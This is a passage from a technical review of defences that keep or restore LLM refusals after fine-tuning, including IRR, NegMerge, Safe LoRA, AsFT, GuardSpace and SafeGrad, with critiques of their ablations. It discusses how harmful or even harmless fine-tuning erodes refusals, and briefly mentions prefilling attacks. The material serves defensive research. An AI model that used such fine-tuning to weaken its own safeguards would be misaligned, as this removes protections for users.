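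The choice of safety vector may explain part of the difference. Seth and colleagues made theirs by training on human preferences for answers that are both helpful and harmless. Bhardwaj and colleagues had avoided this kind of vector because it mixes the two qualities, and used harmful fine-tuning instead. But *LSSF* (2026) reports that a vector made from harmful fine-tuning is mixed too, because it includes a "general suppression component" that makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

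This also affects IRR, because a sign test treats every entry of the safety vector the same. If an entry comes from general suppression, the test flags a change that opposes it, even one that only makes the model more capable. The importance ranking offers some protection if the weight matters little for refusals.

Adding a vector can also overshoot, moving weights past their values in the aligned model. Resetting avoids this because, before recalibration, it leaves each weight at either its aligned or its fine-tuned value. When Seth and colleagues used simple vector addition to repair Llama-3.1-8B after mathematics training, average refusals rose from 77.5% to 96.7%, well above the original model's 80.3%. In a separate run on the medical assistant, a full-strength vector reduced refusals to 13.5% and accuracy on the exam questions to 20.7%.

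### What the ablations establish

Wu and colleagues compared IRR with three reduced versions to see how much each part contributes. One chose the entries to delete at random, another ranked them by importance without regard to sign, and the third left out recalibration. The full method did best. These comparisons are the best direct evidence that the sign test adds something, but the size of the advantage is hard to judge because the results are plotted as curves without the values.

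The ablation suggests that IRR restores more safety than the baseline, random deletion, for the same loss of mathematical ability. But this comparison can't show whether the improvement comes from the sign test or the importance ranking.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used DARE, without adding a safety vector, to drop a random 30% of the delta's entries and rescale the rest so that the delta's average effect stayed the same. On their own benchmark, unsafe answers fell only from 33.6% to 31.5% for LoRA fine-tuning and from 22.2% to 22.0% for full fine-tuning. When random deletion without rescaling restores refusals, it therefore probably does so by shrinking the delta.

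The version that ranks by importance alone gives the cleaner test of signs. For a fixed number of deletions, the entries it removes have at least as much total importance for refusals as those IRR removes, because it selects from the entire delta and IRR selects only from the flagged entries. In the five-weight example, it would reset weights 1 and 2, with a total importance of 1.7, whereas IRR resets weights 1 and 4, with a total of 1.3. So if IRR does better, it can't be because it picked more important weights.

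Even so, the sign test may not be detecting safety conflict. Weights that matter for refusals often matter for other abilities too. Wei and colleagues found that removing the top-scoring weights ruined general accuracy. Because IRR can delete only flagged entries, it has to spread its deletions over less important weights, which could preserve more of the model's mathematical ability whether or not the signs indicate conflict. Any rule that excluded about half of the entries would have a similar effect.

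A good control would be to replace the safety vector with an unrelated task vector, such as that of a model trained to summarise dialogues, and leave the rest of IRR unchanged. The test would still flag about half of the entries and rank them by their importance for refusals, but its signs would contain no information about safety. If the repair still worked as well, the benefit would have to come from the restriction itself. Reversing every sign of the real safety vector would be a stricter control, since IRR would then delete the kind of entry it normally protects.

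Wu and colleagues ran neither control. They tested IRR with new safety vectors, but made them from other samples of the same harmful dataset. That test can show whether the method depends on a particular choice of 1,000 examples, but not whether the vector has to be about safety.

Independent evidence on IRR is also scarce. Seth and colleagues cite IRR but don't include it among their 19 representative methods for repairing a finished model, although they do include RESTA and Safe LoRA. Their comparison therefore can't show whether IRR's advantage holds on other models and under other tests.

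### Harmful training data

Harmful fine-tuning should be the easiest case for the sign test. IRR's safety vector is the reverse of a change produced by harmful fine-tuning, so the delta of a model someone else trained on harmful data should point roughly against this vector. Most of the damaging entries in the delta should therefore have the opposite sign to the vector's entries.

Wu and colleagues tested this case and introduced a variant called IRRmore. Ordinary IRR can delete only flagged entries, so it stops once it has deleted them all. IRRmore goes on to delete entries whose signs agree with the safety vector.

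Under the sign test, those entries count as harmless or even helpful. Wu and colleagues still found a reason to delete them, which suggests that part of the harm lay outside the flagged set. This is possible in theory, because matching signs don't guarantee matching effects on the output. Even if the delta and the safety vector have Gaussian entries and a cosine of −0.5, a third of the entries have matching signs.

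Noise is another possible explanation. Two training runs on harmful data may produce the same compliance through somewhat different weights. An entry that contributes to harm can have either sign where the second run differs from the one that produced the safety vector.

Even if IRRmore succeeded, that would not prove that each matching entry was harmful, because deleting any part of the delta moves the model back towards the aligned original. A fair test would delete equal numbers of matching and opposing entries, with the same importance and size, and compare how much safety each deletion restored.

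Repeating the sign test after IRR could falsely reassure a developer. Once IRR has reset every flagged entry of a harmfully trained model, a second test before recalibration will find no conflict. If entries with matching signs also contribute to harm, the model could still comply with dangerous requests.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Signs can also help to choose which part of a task vector to subtract. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) wanted image models to forget how to recognise one kind of picture while keeping their other abilities. Ordinary task arithmetic does this by subtracting a task vector, but changing the training settings could shift accuracy on the pictures to forget by 15 percentage points.

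NegMerge uses all the training runs instead of picking the best one. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, on the pictures to forget, altering the pictures more strongly for some copies than for others. For each weight, NegMerge keeps the average change if all 30 changes have the same sign and sets it to zero otherwise. It then subtracts the result from the original model, scaled so that the model keeps at least 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs.

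Averaged over eight datasets, NegMerge left the models with the lowest accuracy on the pictures to forget. In CLIP ViT-B/32, it cut this average from 48.1% to 20.8%, while the best single task vector cut it to 23.6%, a plain average of all 30 vectors to 22.5%, and TIES, which resolves sign conflicts by total magnitude, to 26.2%. NegMerge's advantage over the plain average was smaller in the larger ViT-L/14 model, at 17.3% against 18.1%, and it reversed on pictures of cars, where NegMerge left accuracy at 32.7% and the plain average left it at 29.1%.

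Kim and colleagues also tested the sign rule by subtracting only the entries with unanimous signs or only those with conflicting signs. The table gives accuracy on the pictures the model should forget, so lower is better. Accuracy on ImageNet was between 60.2% and 60.9% after every edit.

| Entries subtracted | Cars | Textures | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.6% | 43.9% | 63.3% |
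| All | 31.7% | 29.6% | 51.4% |
| Unanimous signs only | 27.4% | 27.2% | 47.2% |
| Conflicting signs only | 40.2% | 31.9% | 58.3% |

Subtracting the entries with conflicting signs gave the worst result on all eight datasets, which is good evidence that unanimous signs help to locate the behaviour. But the conflicting entries also had a substantial effect. Subtracting them alone achieved 60% of the reduction that subtracting the unanimous entries achieved for cars, 72% for textures and 31% for scenes.

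NegMerge changes only 5–10% of the model's weights. Some of this sparsity comes from the training set-up, which left 47.55% of the weights unchanged in every run. NegMerge keeps about 10–18% of the weights that did change. If the signs were random and independent across the 30 runs, with either sign equally likely, all 30 would agree at about two weights in a billion, so the runs clearly had a lot in common.

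Kim and colleagues' results support their claim that greater sparsity leads to better forgetting only up to a point. On cars, accuracy fell from 30.5% with 5 runs to 26.0% with 15, then rose to 27.4% with 30, while the share of zeros kept growing. They also did not compare NegMerge with a random selection of the same number of entries. DARE had shown that a small random sample can preserve much of a task vector's effect, so this control would help separate the benefit of sign agreement from that of sparsity.

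### Why agreement and conflict are different tests

NegMerge tests whether repeated training on one task reliably moves a weight in the same direction, while IRR tests whether training on two different tasks moves it in opposite directions. If the first test works, that doesn't imply that the second does.

Suppose a weight's change in each run is a fixed average plus Gaussian noise. If the average is one standard deviation from zero, the chance that 30 runs all share its sign is less than 1%. At two standard deviations the chance is about 50%, and at three it is 96%. Requiring all 30 runs to agree in sign therefore selects changes that are large relative to their noise. This is in effect a magnitude test with a separate scale for each weight, and it uses no information about any other behaviour.

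A weight change that is consistent across training runs can still affect two behaviours. If every run of mathematics training raises a weight by 0.3, that weight probably matters for learning mathematics, but we can't tell from this whether raising it also weakens refusals. NegMerge protects other abilities only indirectly, by changing fewer weights and by checking accuracy on ImageNet when setting how strongly to apply the changes.

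The indirect protection seems to work in image models. Kim and colleagues added their vectors to the original model to improve its recognition of cars. Accuracy on cars was nearly the same with NegMerge (87.1%) as with the plain average (87.2%), but ImageNet accuracy was higher with NegMerge (61.7%) than with the plain average (55.3%). Dropping the entries with inconsistent signs therefore removed changes that harmed other abilities and contributed little to recognizing cars.

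In the same data, only about 44% of the weights that changed moved in the same direction in all five runs on pictures of cars, even though the runs shared their starting weights and pictures. If language models are similar, many of the sign conflicts IRR finds between one safety vector and one fine-tuning delta could disappear or reverse on retraining. IRR could reduce this problem by building several safety vectors and using only the entries whose signs agree, but the fine-tuning delta would still be noisy.

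Kim and colleagues expect their method to extend to language models, but they tested it only on image classification. They also acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for it.

### Comparing importance for two behaviours

Another group of methods ignores signs and asks which behaviour depends more on each weight. The best known comes from research on unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) computes a Fisher importance score on the examples to forget and another on the data to retain. As *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) writes the rule, it selects weight i if

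Fᵢ(forget) / Fᵢ(retain) ≥ threshold

The method then shrinks the selected weights towards zero. It uses the same comparison to set how much each weight shrinks, so a weight just over the threshold changes less than one that matters almost only for the examples to forget.

Both scores are necessary. *FiCABU* (2025), which adapts the method to small devices, explains that removing weights based only on their importance for the forgotten data would severely reduce accuracy on everything else. Wei and colleagues found the same problem with refusals. IRR accounts for the harm to mathematics only afterwards, when it recalibrates.

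A safety repair could use the ratio from the start. It would apply the rule to the fine-tuning delta rather than the weights themselves, because shrinking a weight to zero would also destroy knowledge from before fine-tuning. If the five invented weights have importance scores for mathematics of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.1, the ratios of refusal importance to mathematics importance are 4, 3, 0.25, 0.5 and 2, and a threshold of 1 selects weights 1, 2 and 5.

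If both behaviours were close to an optimum, refusals before the mathematics training and mathematics after it, and the weights act independently, then resetting weights 1, 2 and 5, as the ratio rule does, would repair 82% of the damage to refusals. It would also cause 29% of the mathematics loss that would come from deleting the whole delta. IRR resets weights 1 and 4, which would repair 17% of the damage and cause 11% of the loss. The ratio rule repairs more for each unit of mathematics lost because it avoids weight 4, where a reset harms mathematics twice as much as it helps refusals. It can also reset weights 2 and 5, which the sign test protects.

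The example assumes an optimum, which favours the ratio rule. If refusals still have room to improve, the rule may delete a change that was helping them, because squared gradients don't record direction. The rule also relies on diagonal Fisher scores, which ignore interactions between weights. In IRR's ablation, adding signs improved on refusal importance alone, which suggests that direction matters in practice, but the ablation didn't include importance for mathematics.

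*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) later made the rule easier to apply by replacing the Fisher score with one that needs no labels. At the time of forgetting, a developer needs only unlabelled examples of what to forget. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) still used Selective Synaptic Dampening as a comparison method.

Repairs for language models use parts of the same idea. *SLDR* (2026) describes a method that uses gradients to find and restore safety-relevant weights while limiting the loss of task performance. It also describes Antidote, which, after fine-tuning, removes weights associated with harmful behaviour. But selecting weights by importance doesn't guarantee a strong repair. In a comparison in *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), a pruning method called SPLoRA reduced attack success by only about a seventh, and 46.8% of attacks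 still succeeded.

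## Experiments that project updates relative to a safety direction

A weight that a sign test flags may do no harm, because other changes in the same matrix can cancel its effect. Several methods avoid this problem by comparing whole matrices or gradients, then projecting the update to keep only the component inside, or outside, a chosen set of directions. They differ on which component is safe to keep. Some keep the part that lies along the change made by safety training, while others keep the part that doesn't affect the model's outputs on harmful prompts. In a simple linear unit, one approach can keep exactly what the other removes.

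### Safe LoRA's matrix test

*Safe LoRA* (2024) describes a repair that treats each weight matrix separately after fine-tuning. For each matrix, V is the corresponding part of a safety vector. The default aligned and unaligned models are a chat model and its base model, which many developers of open models publish, so the repair needs no data. The method computes

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying an update ΔW by C gives its image, CΔW. If the cosine between the update and its image falls below a threshold, the image replaces the update. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

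| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| V | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C | (2.85, 0) | (0, 0.32) |
| Update ΔW | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| Image CΔW | (2.85, −2.85) | (0.95, −0.95) |

The cosine in this invented example is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would trigger the replacement. The projection enlarges the update's first row and shrinks the second because safety training changed the first row more.

C is not a true projector. A projector leaves its own output unchanged, but applying C again would turn the rows into (8.1, −8.1) and (0.3, −0.3). The developers offer C as a faster substitute for the exact projector, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. But when V is square and invertible, the exact projector is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The matrices they fine-tuned in Llama-2-7B are square, yet they report that the exact version repaired the model almost as well as C did. Numerical error in the inversion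 might explain this.

The test also can't distinguish an update that follows V from one that opposes it. Reversing an update also reverses its image, so the cosine stays the same, and it is never negative. If fine-tuning completely undid the safety training in the example, changing the matrix by −V, the cosine would be 0.96 and the update would pass, whereas a sign test would flag every non-zero entry. Safe LoRA instead treats an update as conflicting when it mostly affects outputs that safety training barely changed.

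The effect of replacing an update depends on the size of V. For a square matrix, C scales directions by an average factor equal to the root-mean-square size of V's entries, which is 1.6 in the example. Real weight changes are far smaller. Yu and colleagues typically found changes of up to about 0.002 per weight in ordinary fine-tuning. If chat training changed each weight by that much, the average factor for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would be 0.002. Replacing an update in a random direction would then nearly delete it, leaving at most 13% of its length.

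The published results are consistent with the repair nearly deleting the update. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness from 1.06 to 4.66 on a five-point scale. Applying the repair to every matrix returned harmfulness to 1.06 and attack success to 3.03%, their values before the training. Near-deletion would also explain why Safe LoRA erased almost all the mathematical skill in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

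The threshold lets the method leave most of the fine-tuned matrices unchanged. The developers fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the 100 harmful examples, and a threshold of 0.35 selected only about 11% of the updated matrices. Attack success fell from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summary score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, was 34% before fine-tuning and 50.7% after it, and the method lowered it to 49.8%. As controls, the developers could have reset the selected matrices to their aligned values, and then reset equally many at random. They did neither, so the benefit of C itself is unknown. Mixing ten safety examples into the training data worked nearly as well, with attack success of 10.3% and a summary score of 50.2%.

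### Layer-wise and low-rank variants

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares Safe LoRA with its own variant on four models after ordinary mathematics training. Both methods apply the same cosine test. Where a matrix fails, SafeMERGE blends its update with one from a LoRA trained to answer harmful prompts safely, instead of replacing the update with its projection. The task update usually gets 70–80% of the weight in the blend.

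| Model | Unsafe answers, fine-tuned | With Safe LoRA | With SafeMERGE | GSM8K, fine-tuned | With Safe LoRA | With SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

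Safe LoRA helped the Llama models considerably and the Qwen models very little. SafeMERGE did better than Safe LoRA on safety in all four models, but it had the advantage of extra safety training. Simply mixing 2,500 safety examples into the mathematics data reduced unsafe answers to between 7.5% and 13.7%.

Djuhera and colleagues' threshold can't catch updates opposed to the safety direction, as the −V example shows, though they say it catches both opposed and perpendicular updates.

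They also tested direction against magnitude by selecting matrices by Euclidean distance instead of cosine. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left 17.4% of answers unsafe and cut GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%, far below the original model's 73.8%. That looks like strong evidence against magnitude tests. But it isn't obvious why blending the wrong matrices of two working models would do so much damage, so something else may have gone wrong.

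Their results with TIES are more relevant to signs, because TIES elects a sign for each weight. When they used TIES instead of the plain blend, accuracy fell back close to the original model's level in seven of eight comparisons, and unsafe answers became more common in six of the eight. For Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K accuracy was 56.7% with TIES and 78.4% without it. Electing signs therefore mostly removed what fine-tuning had taught, without improving safety.

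LSSF narrows the safety vector itself. According to Djuhera and colleagues, it uses singular value decomposition to find a low-rank safety subspace, then restores safety by adding and subtracting weights.

### Penalising movement off the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, constrain the update during training, using the same chat-minus-base difference V. They minimise

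task loss + λ × (length of the part of ΔW perpendicular to V)²

This treats any movement away from the line through V as a conflict.

They justify this by moving a model's weights in various directions until it became unsafe. They could move 13 times as far along V as along a direction produced by harmful fine-tuning in Llama-2-7B, 44 times as far in Qwen-2-7B and 67 times as far in Gemma-2-9B. They infer that a model is safe only in a narrow corridor along V, but the harmful direction is only one of millions perpendicular to V. The earlier work they build on found that models stay safe after moderate movement in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to V.

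The harmful direction had a cosine of only about 0.0006 with V. If harmful fine-tuning simply undid chat training, the cosine would be strongly negative. By the arccosine formula, the two would disagree in sign on about 50% of the weights, as two unrelated deltas would. A chat-minus-base vector is therefore a poor basis for a sign test. Wu and colleagues' safety vector, which comes from harmful fine-tuning, doesn't have this problem.

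Yang and colleagues instead conclude from the tiny cosine that the harmful direction is unusually close to perpendicular to V, and that V must therefore encode safety. They compare it with random directions, which had a cosine of 0.0085 with V. However, random directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix should have cosines of around 0.0002, well below both the harmful direction's cosine and 0.0085.

The small cosine also affects how the penalty works. At 0.0006, less than a millionth of the update's squared length lies along V, so penalising the perpendicular part is practically the same as penalising the whole update. AsFT may work mainly by keeping the weights close to their aligned values, in which case the choice of V would hardly matter. (If one applied the paper's projection formula to each square matrix, the penalty would be zero, because the projector is again the identity. Substituting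 Safe LoRA's C would again penalise nearly everything.)

The main ablation doesn't settle whether the direction V matters or only the size of the update. Penalising movement along V, instead of perpendicular to it, left harmfulness high at every penalty strength, but this would be expected if almost none of the update lies along V. The experiment lacks a control with an ordinary penalty on the length of ΔW.

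In its developers' tests, AsFT improved safety with little loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned four models to classify news, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. On average, AsFT reduced unsafe answers from 43.1% to 7.6%, while accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.8%. Safe LoRA left 12.2% of answers unsafe, with 84.8% accuracy. On GSM8K, AsFT reduced unsafe answers in Llama-2-7B from 56.0% to 14.4%.

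AsFT performed less well in a rerun by other researchers. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* applied it to full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Across three tasks, unsafe answers in Llama-2-7B fell from 52.5% to 18.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped in all four models tested, by 4 to 36 points in the main results and by 8 to 11 points in a second set of runs. Such losses are plausible if the penalty restrains all learning, but the undefended Llama-2-7B had an oddly high GSM8K score of 70.8%, compared with 43.1% in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

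### Leaving outputs on harmful prompts unchanged

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, start from the model's activations instead of a weight difference. Their method, GuardSpace, runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the inputs X that each layer receives. It then restricts the layer's update to satisfy

ΔW × X = 0

so the update has no effect on those inputs. This is Störk's condition for not damaging an old task, with refusals as the old task.

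Suppose harmful requests always give a linear unit inputs proportional to (1, 1), and fine-tuning would change the unit's weights by (−3, −1). That change would lower its output on the input (1, 1) by 4. GuardSpace keeps only the component of the change perpendicular to (1, 1), which is (−1, 1), so the effect on harmful requests vanishes. The projection also shrinks the effect on a word problem with input (1, 0) from −3 to −1.

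To find the permitted directions, the method computes XXᵀ and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero. If every adapted layer follows the rule exactly, the network's answers to the sampled prompts don't change, because the first layer's output stays the same, so the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the network.

But the guarantee covers only the tokens in the sampled prompts. It fixes the probabilities for the first token of the answer, while later tokens depend on inputs that may lie outside X. An attacker who prefills the answer also creates such inputs. Exactly zero eigenvalues may also not exist, because the projector uses 520 prompts, which at about eight tokens each supply enough inputs to span all 4,096 directions. In practice the method probably has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate.

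Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, again with 10% harmful examples. They also initialise the LoRA from the parts of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts, and their ablation separates the effect of this initialisation from that of the projection.

| Training method | Unsafe answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
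| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projection provides nearly all the safety. The cause of the higher accuracy is less clear, because GuardSpace used a rank of 128 and the ordinary LoRA used a rank of 8. The number of prompts used to build the projector also mattered. Unsafe answers fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to 4–6% with more than 220.

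Zhang and colleagues report that GuardSpace beats AsFT, which left 14.4% of answers unsafe, with 26.0% accuracy. Their Llama-2 figures for AsFT and Safe LoRA are identical to Yang and colleagues', so they probably copied the figures rather than rerunning the methods.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses a similar projection but argues that constraining weights isn't enough, because a change in a layer's input can change its output even when the layer's own weights stay fixed. This objection applies to the paper's own method, which constrains only the feed-forward down-projections. It wouldn't apply to a model that satisfied the null-space rule exactly at every layer, because the layers' inputs on the sampled prompts couldn't shift.

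The remedy is a second constraint on activations. A sparse autoencoder identifies 100 features associated with refusals. Training then penalises changes in them on harmful prompts. These are the shares of unsafe answers after harmless fine-tuning, averaged over three tasks:

| Model | No defence | AsFT | Projection only | Activation penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
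| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 32.2% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 22.1% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Combining the constraints helped three models. Mistral-7B was safer with the projection alone, which contradicts the paper's claim that the combination is needed. The combination did give Mistral-7B higher task accuracy.

Fine-tuning under both constraints can still make a model unsafe. In a test of learning rates, unsafe answers rose to 68%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the published algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments use AdamW, which then rescales it and can push the update back into the excluded directions. GuardSpace avoids this by building the projector into the LoRA itself, so the restriction holds with any optimiser.

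### Removing conflict from each gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, look for conflict at every training step. They compute one gradient for the user's task and another for safety, and count a negative cosine between them as conflict. When they find one, they subtract the opposing part:

new task gradient = g − (g·s / s·s) × s

where g is the task gradient and s the safety gradient. They then add the safety gradient and take the training step.

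If s = (1, 1) and g = (1, −3), their dot product is −2. The negative sign means they conflict, so the formula changes g to (2, −2), which is perpendicular to s. A sign test would flag only the second weight, and deleting that entry would leave (1, 0). If g were (3, −1), the sign test would flag the second weight again, but SafeGrad would leave g unchanged because the dot product would be +2.

The safety loss measures how far the model's output probabilities on 100 harmful prompts have moved from the original model's. At the first step they haven't moved, so the safety gradient is zero and the test can't find a conflict, whatever the training data. Once the weights have changed by Δ, the safety gradient is approximately FΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for those prompts. The test then checks whether the next step would increase the safety loss further, so it can detect drift that a check at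 the start would miss.

On harmless data, Yi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 and concluded that there was no conflict. The cosine fell to −0.05 with 25% harmful data and to −0.16 when all the data was harmful. But Guo and colleagues made refusals collapse with 100 harmless examples, so finding no conflict by this measure is not good evidence of safety. The main SafeGrad experiments all include at least 5% harmful data, so they don't test harmless data alone.

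With 5–25% harmful data, the method worked well in all three models. The training task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeGrad | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.4% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | 2.9% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 95.0% |

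It's unclear how much of this comes from removing the conflict, because SafeGrad also trains on safety at every step. The choice of safety loss made a large difference. With ten safety examples, 4.6% of answers were unsafe with the loss described above, compared with 31.5% with ordinary training on refusals. Yi and colleagues didn't test the better loss without the projection, which would show how much the projection adds. They report that the cosine between the two gradients rises to zero after the subtraction, but the formula guarantees this whether or not the projection improves safety.

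### Where the two prescriptions diverge

| Method | Source of the directions | What counts as conflict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Chat weights minus base weights | A low cosine between the update and its image | Replace the update with its image |
| AsFT | Chat weights minus base weights | Movement perpendicular to the difference | Penalise it during training |
| GuardSpace | Activations on harmful prompts | Any change in outputs on those prompts | Exclude it from the update |
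| SafeGrad | Gradients on harmful prompts | A task gradient that opposes the safety gradient | Subtract the opposing part |

AsFT and GuardSpace seem to contradict each other. In the linear unit above, suppose safety training on harmful requests changed the weights by s = (1, 1). Cheng and colleagues showed that after brief training a unit's task vector is roughly a weighted sum of its training inputs, so we would expect a vector like this. The update (−3, −1) then splits into (−2, −2), which lies along s, and (−1, 1), which is perpendicular to it. AsFT penalises only the second part, while GuardSpace removes the first and keeps the second. GuardSpace's approach works better in this case because (−2, −2) does all the damage to refusals. If the update had been (3, 1), GuardSpace would still have removed the part along s, even though that part would have strengthened refusals.

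In real models the two rules are not exact opposites, because V reflects many kinds of input, not only harmful requests. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so moving along V in either direction may have little effect on refusals. That would help to explain why Yang and colleagues could move so far along it safely.

Safe LoRA and GuardSpace can be combined because they act on different sides of an update. A rank-one update reads one direction of a layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. Safe LoRA multiplies the update on the left, which changes the direction it writes to, and GuardSpace multiplies it on the right, which changes the direction it reads. With both, an update could write only to directions that chat training changed a lot and still leave the layer's output unchanged for every input that harmful prompts produce.

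The choice matters most for two kinds of update. The first undoes chat training by moving along −V. AsFT does not penalise this update, and it passes Safe LoRA's test in the worked example, but it violates GuardSpace's rule if it changes outputs on the sampled prompts. The second uses only inputs absent from harmful prompts. GuardSpace does not restrict this learning, but AsFT penalises nearly all of it. GuardSpace's rule is closer to functional conflict in this respect, because it refers to outputs.

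Yang and colleagues tested a variant that is closer to GuardSpace's approach. For models without a published base version, they derive a direction from harmful fine-tuning and penalise movement along it. Across five training-set sizes, this reduced unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0% on average, while the standard method reduced them to 3.2%. If the standard penalty mostly limits the length of the update, it would also block harmful movement that a single measured direction misses.

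*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* comes closest to comparing the two rules directly, with results for AsFT and for projection alone. Projection left 2 to 13 percentage points fewer unsafe answers than AsFT in all four models. Its GSM8K accuracy was only 0.7 to 2.1 points higher, so it allowed little more task learning. The experiment also didn't match the lengths of the updates, and a method that keeps updates shorter may be safer regardless of their direction.

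## Controlled tests of whether safety has directions of its own

Projection methods differ in which part of an update they keep, but most rely on the assumption that safety has its own directions in a model's weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, without proposing a defence. In five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, the directions they tried mattered for mathematics as well as safety.

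### Splitting an update by the alignment directions

The test starts from the chat-minus-base difference that Safe LoRA and AsFT use. Singular value decomposition expresses each matrix of that difference as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. The output directions of the largest pieces form the candidate safety subspace. A projection then splits any later update into a part whose output lies in that subspace and a part whose output is orthogonal to it.

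The invented matrix V from the Safe LoRA example had rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so its largest piece writes only to the first output. For an update with rows (1, −1) and (3, −3), keeping only the top direction leaves (1, −1) and (0, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 0) and (3, −3). The part along that direction has 10% of the update's energy, or squared length.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, and on a mixture that was 20% harmful. They projected the three updates, using between 1% and 99% of the directions, and measured accuracy on GSM8K and the harmfulness of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. As controls, they used the same number of directions, either drawn at random from the pieces of the alignment difference or taken from a random matrix.

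### Keeping only the top directions

The harmful update had no more of its energy in the subspace than the mathematics update, whereas it should have had more if the subspace were specific to safety. The energy in the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, at about the same rate for both updates and for random directions.

The effects on behaviour were less even. This table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the full update's effect remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. The random directions are the ones taken from the pieces of the alignment difference.

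| Model | Mathematics gain, top directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Increase in harm, top directions | Increase in harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Average | 29% | 19% | 37% | 17% |

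The top directions usually strengthened both behaviours, so Ponkshe and colleagues interpret them as directions in which the model is sensitive to any kind of training. On average, they preserved 21 percentage points more of the harm than random directions did, and 10 points more of the mathematics gain. The gap between those two figures may be noise, because the published accuracies have only two digits and Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose only seven points with training, so a single point is 14% of its gain.

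This result supports the suspicion that Safe LoRA restores refusals mainly by shrinking the update. Safe LoRA's matrix C also acts on the output side and gives most weight to the top directions of the same difference, which are the directions through which harmful training did the most damage for a given amount of energy.

Projecting an update onto 99% of the directions should leave it almost intact, but doing so removed 16–35% of the increase in harm. A likely reason is that the procedure can keep only as many output directions as the matrix's smaller dimension. In Llama-2-7B, two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer have 11,008 outputs and only 4,096 inputs, so the procedure always discards about 63% of their output directions. This flaw affects the top and random directions alike, so the comparison between them is still valid.

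The researchers repeated the experiment with a narrower update, made by training base models only on safe answers. This should isolate safety better than chat training does, but the training hardly worked. Harmfulness in Llama-2-7B fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official chat model scored 1.74. The results for the chat models are more informative, because an update that leaves a model still answering many harmful requests is a poor test of whether safety has its own directions.

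### Removing directions from a mixed update

A developer who suspects that some training examples were harmful would like to remove their effect and keep the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this by removing the top alignment directions from the mixed update. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, without clearly reducing harmfulness more.

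The numerical tables for this experiment are confusing, because their captions describe keeping directions rather than removing them. The numbers fit the captions, since both scores rise with the share of directions. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Share of directions kept | Accuracy, top | Accuracy, random | Harmfulness, top | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 2.80 | 2.80 |
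| 25% | 20% | 16% | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 50% | 25% | 22% | 3.05 | 3.03 |
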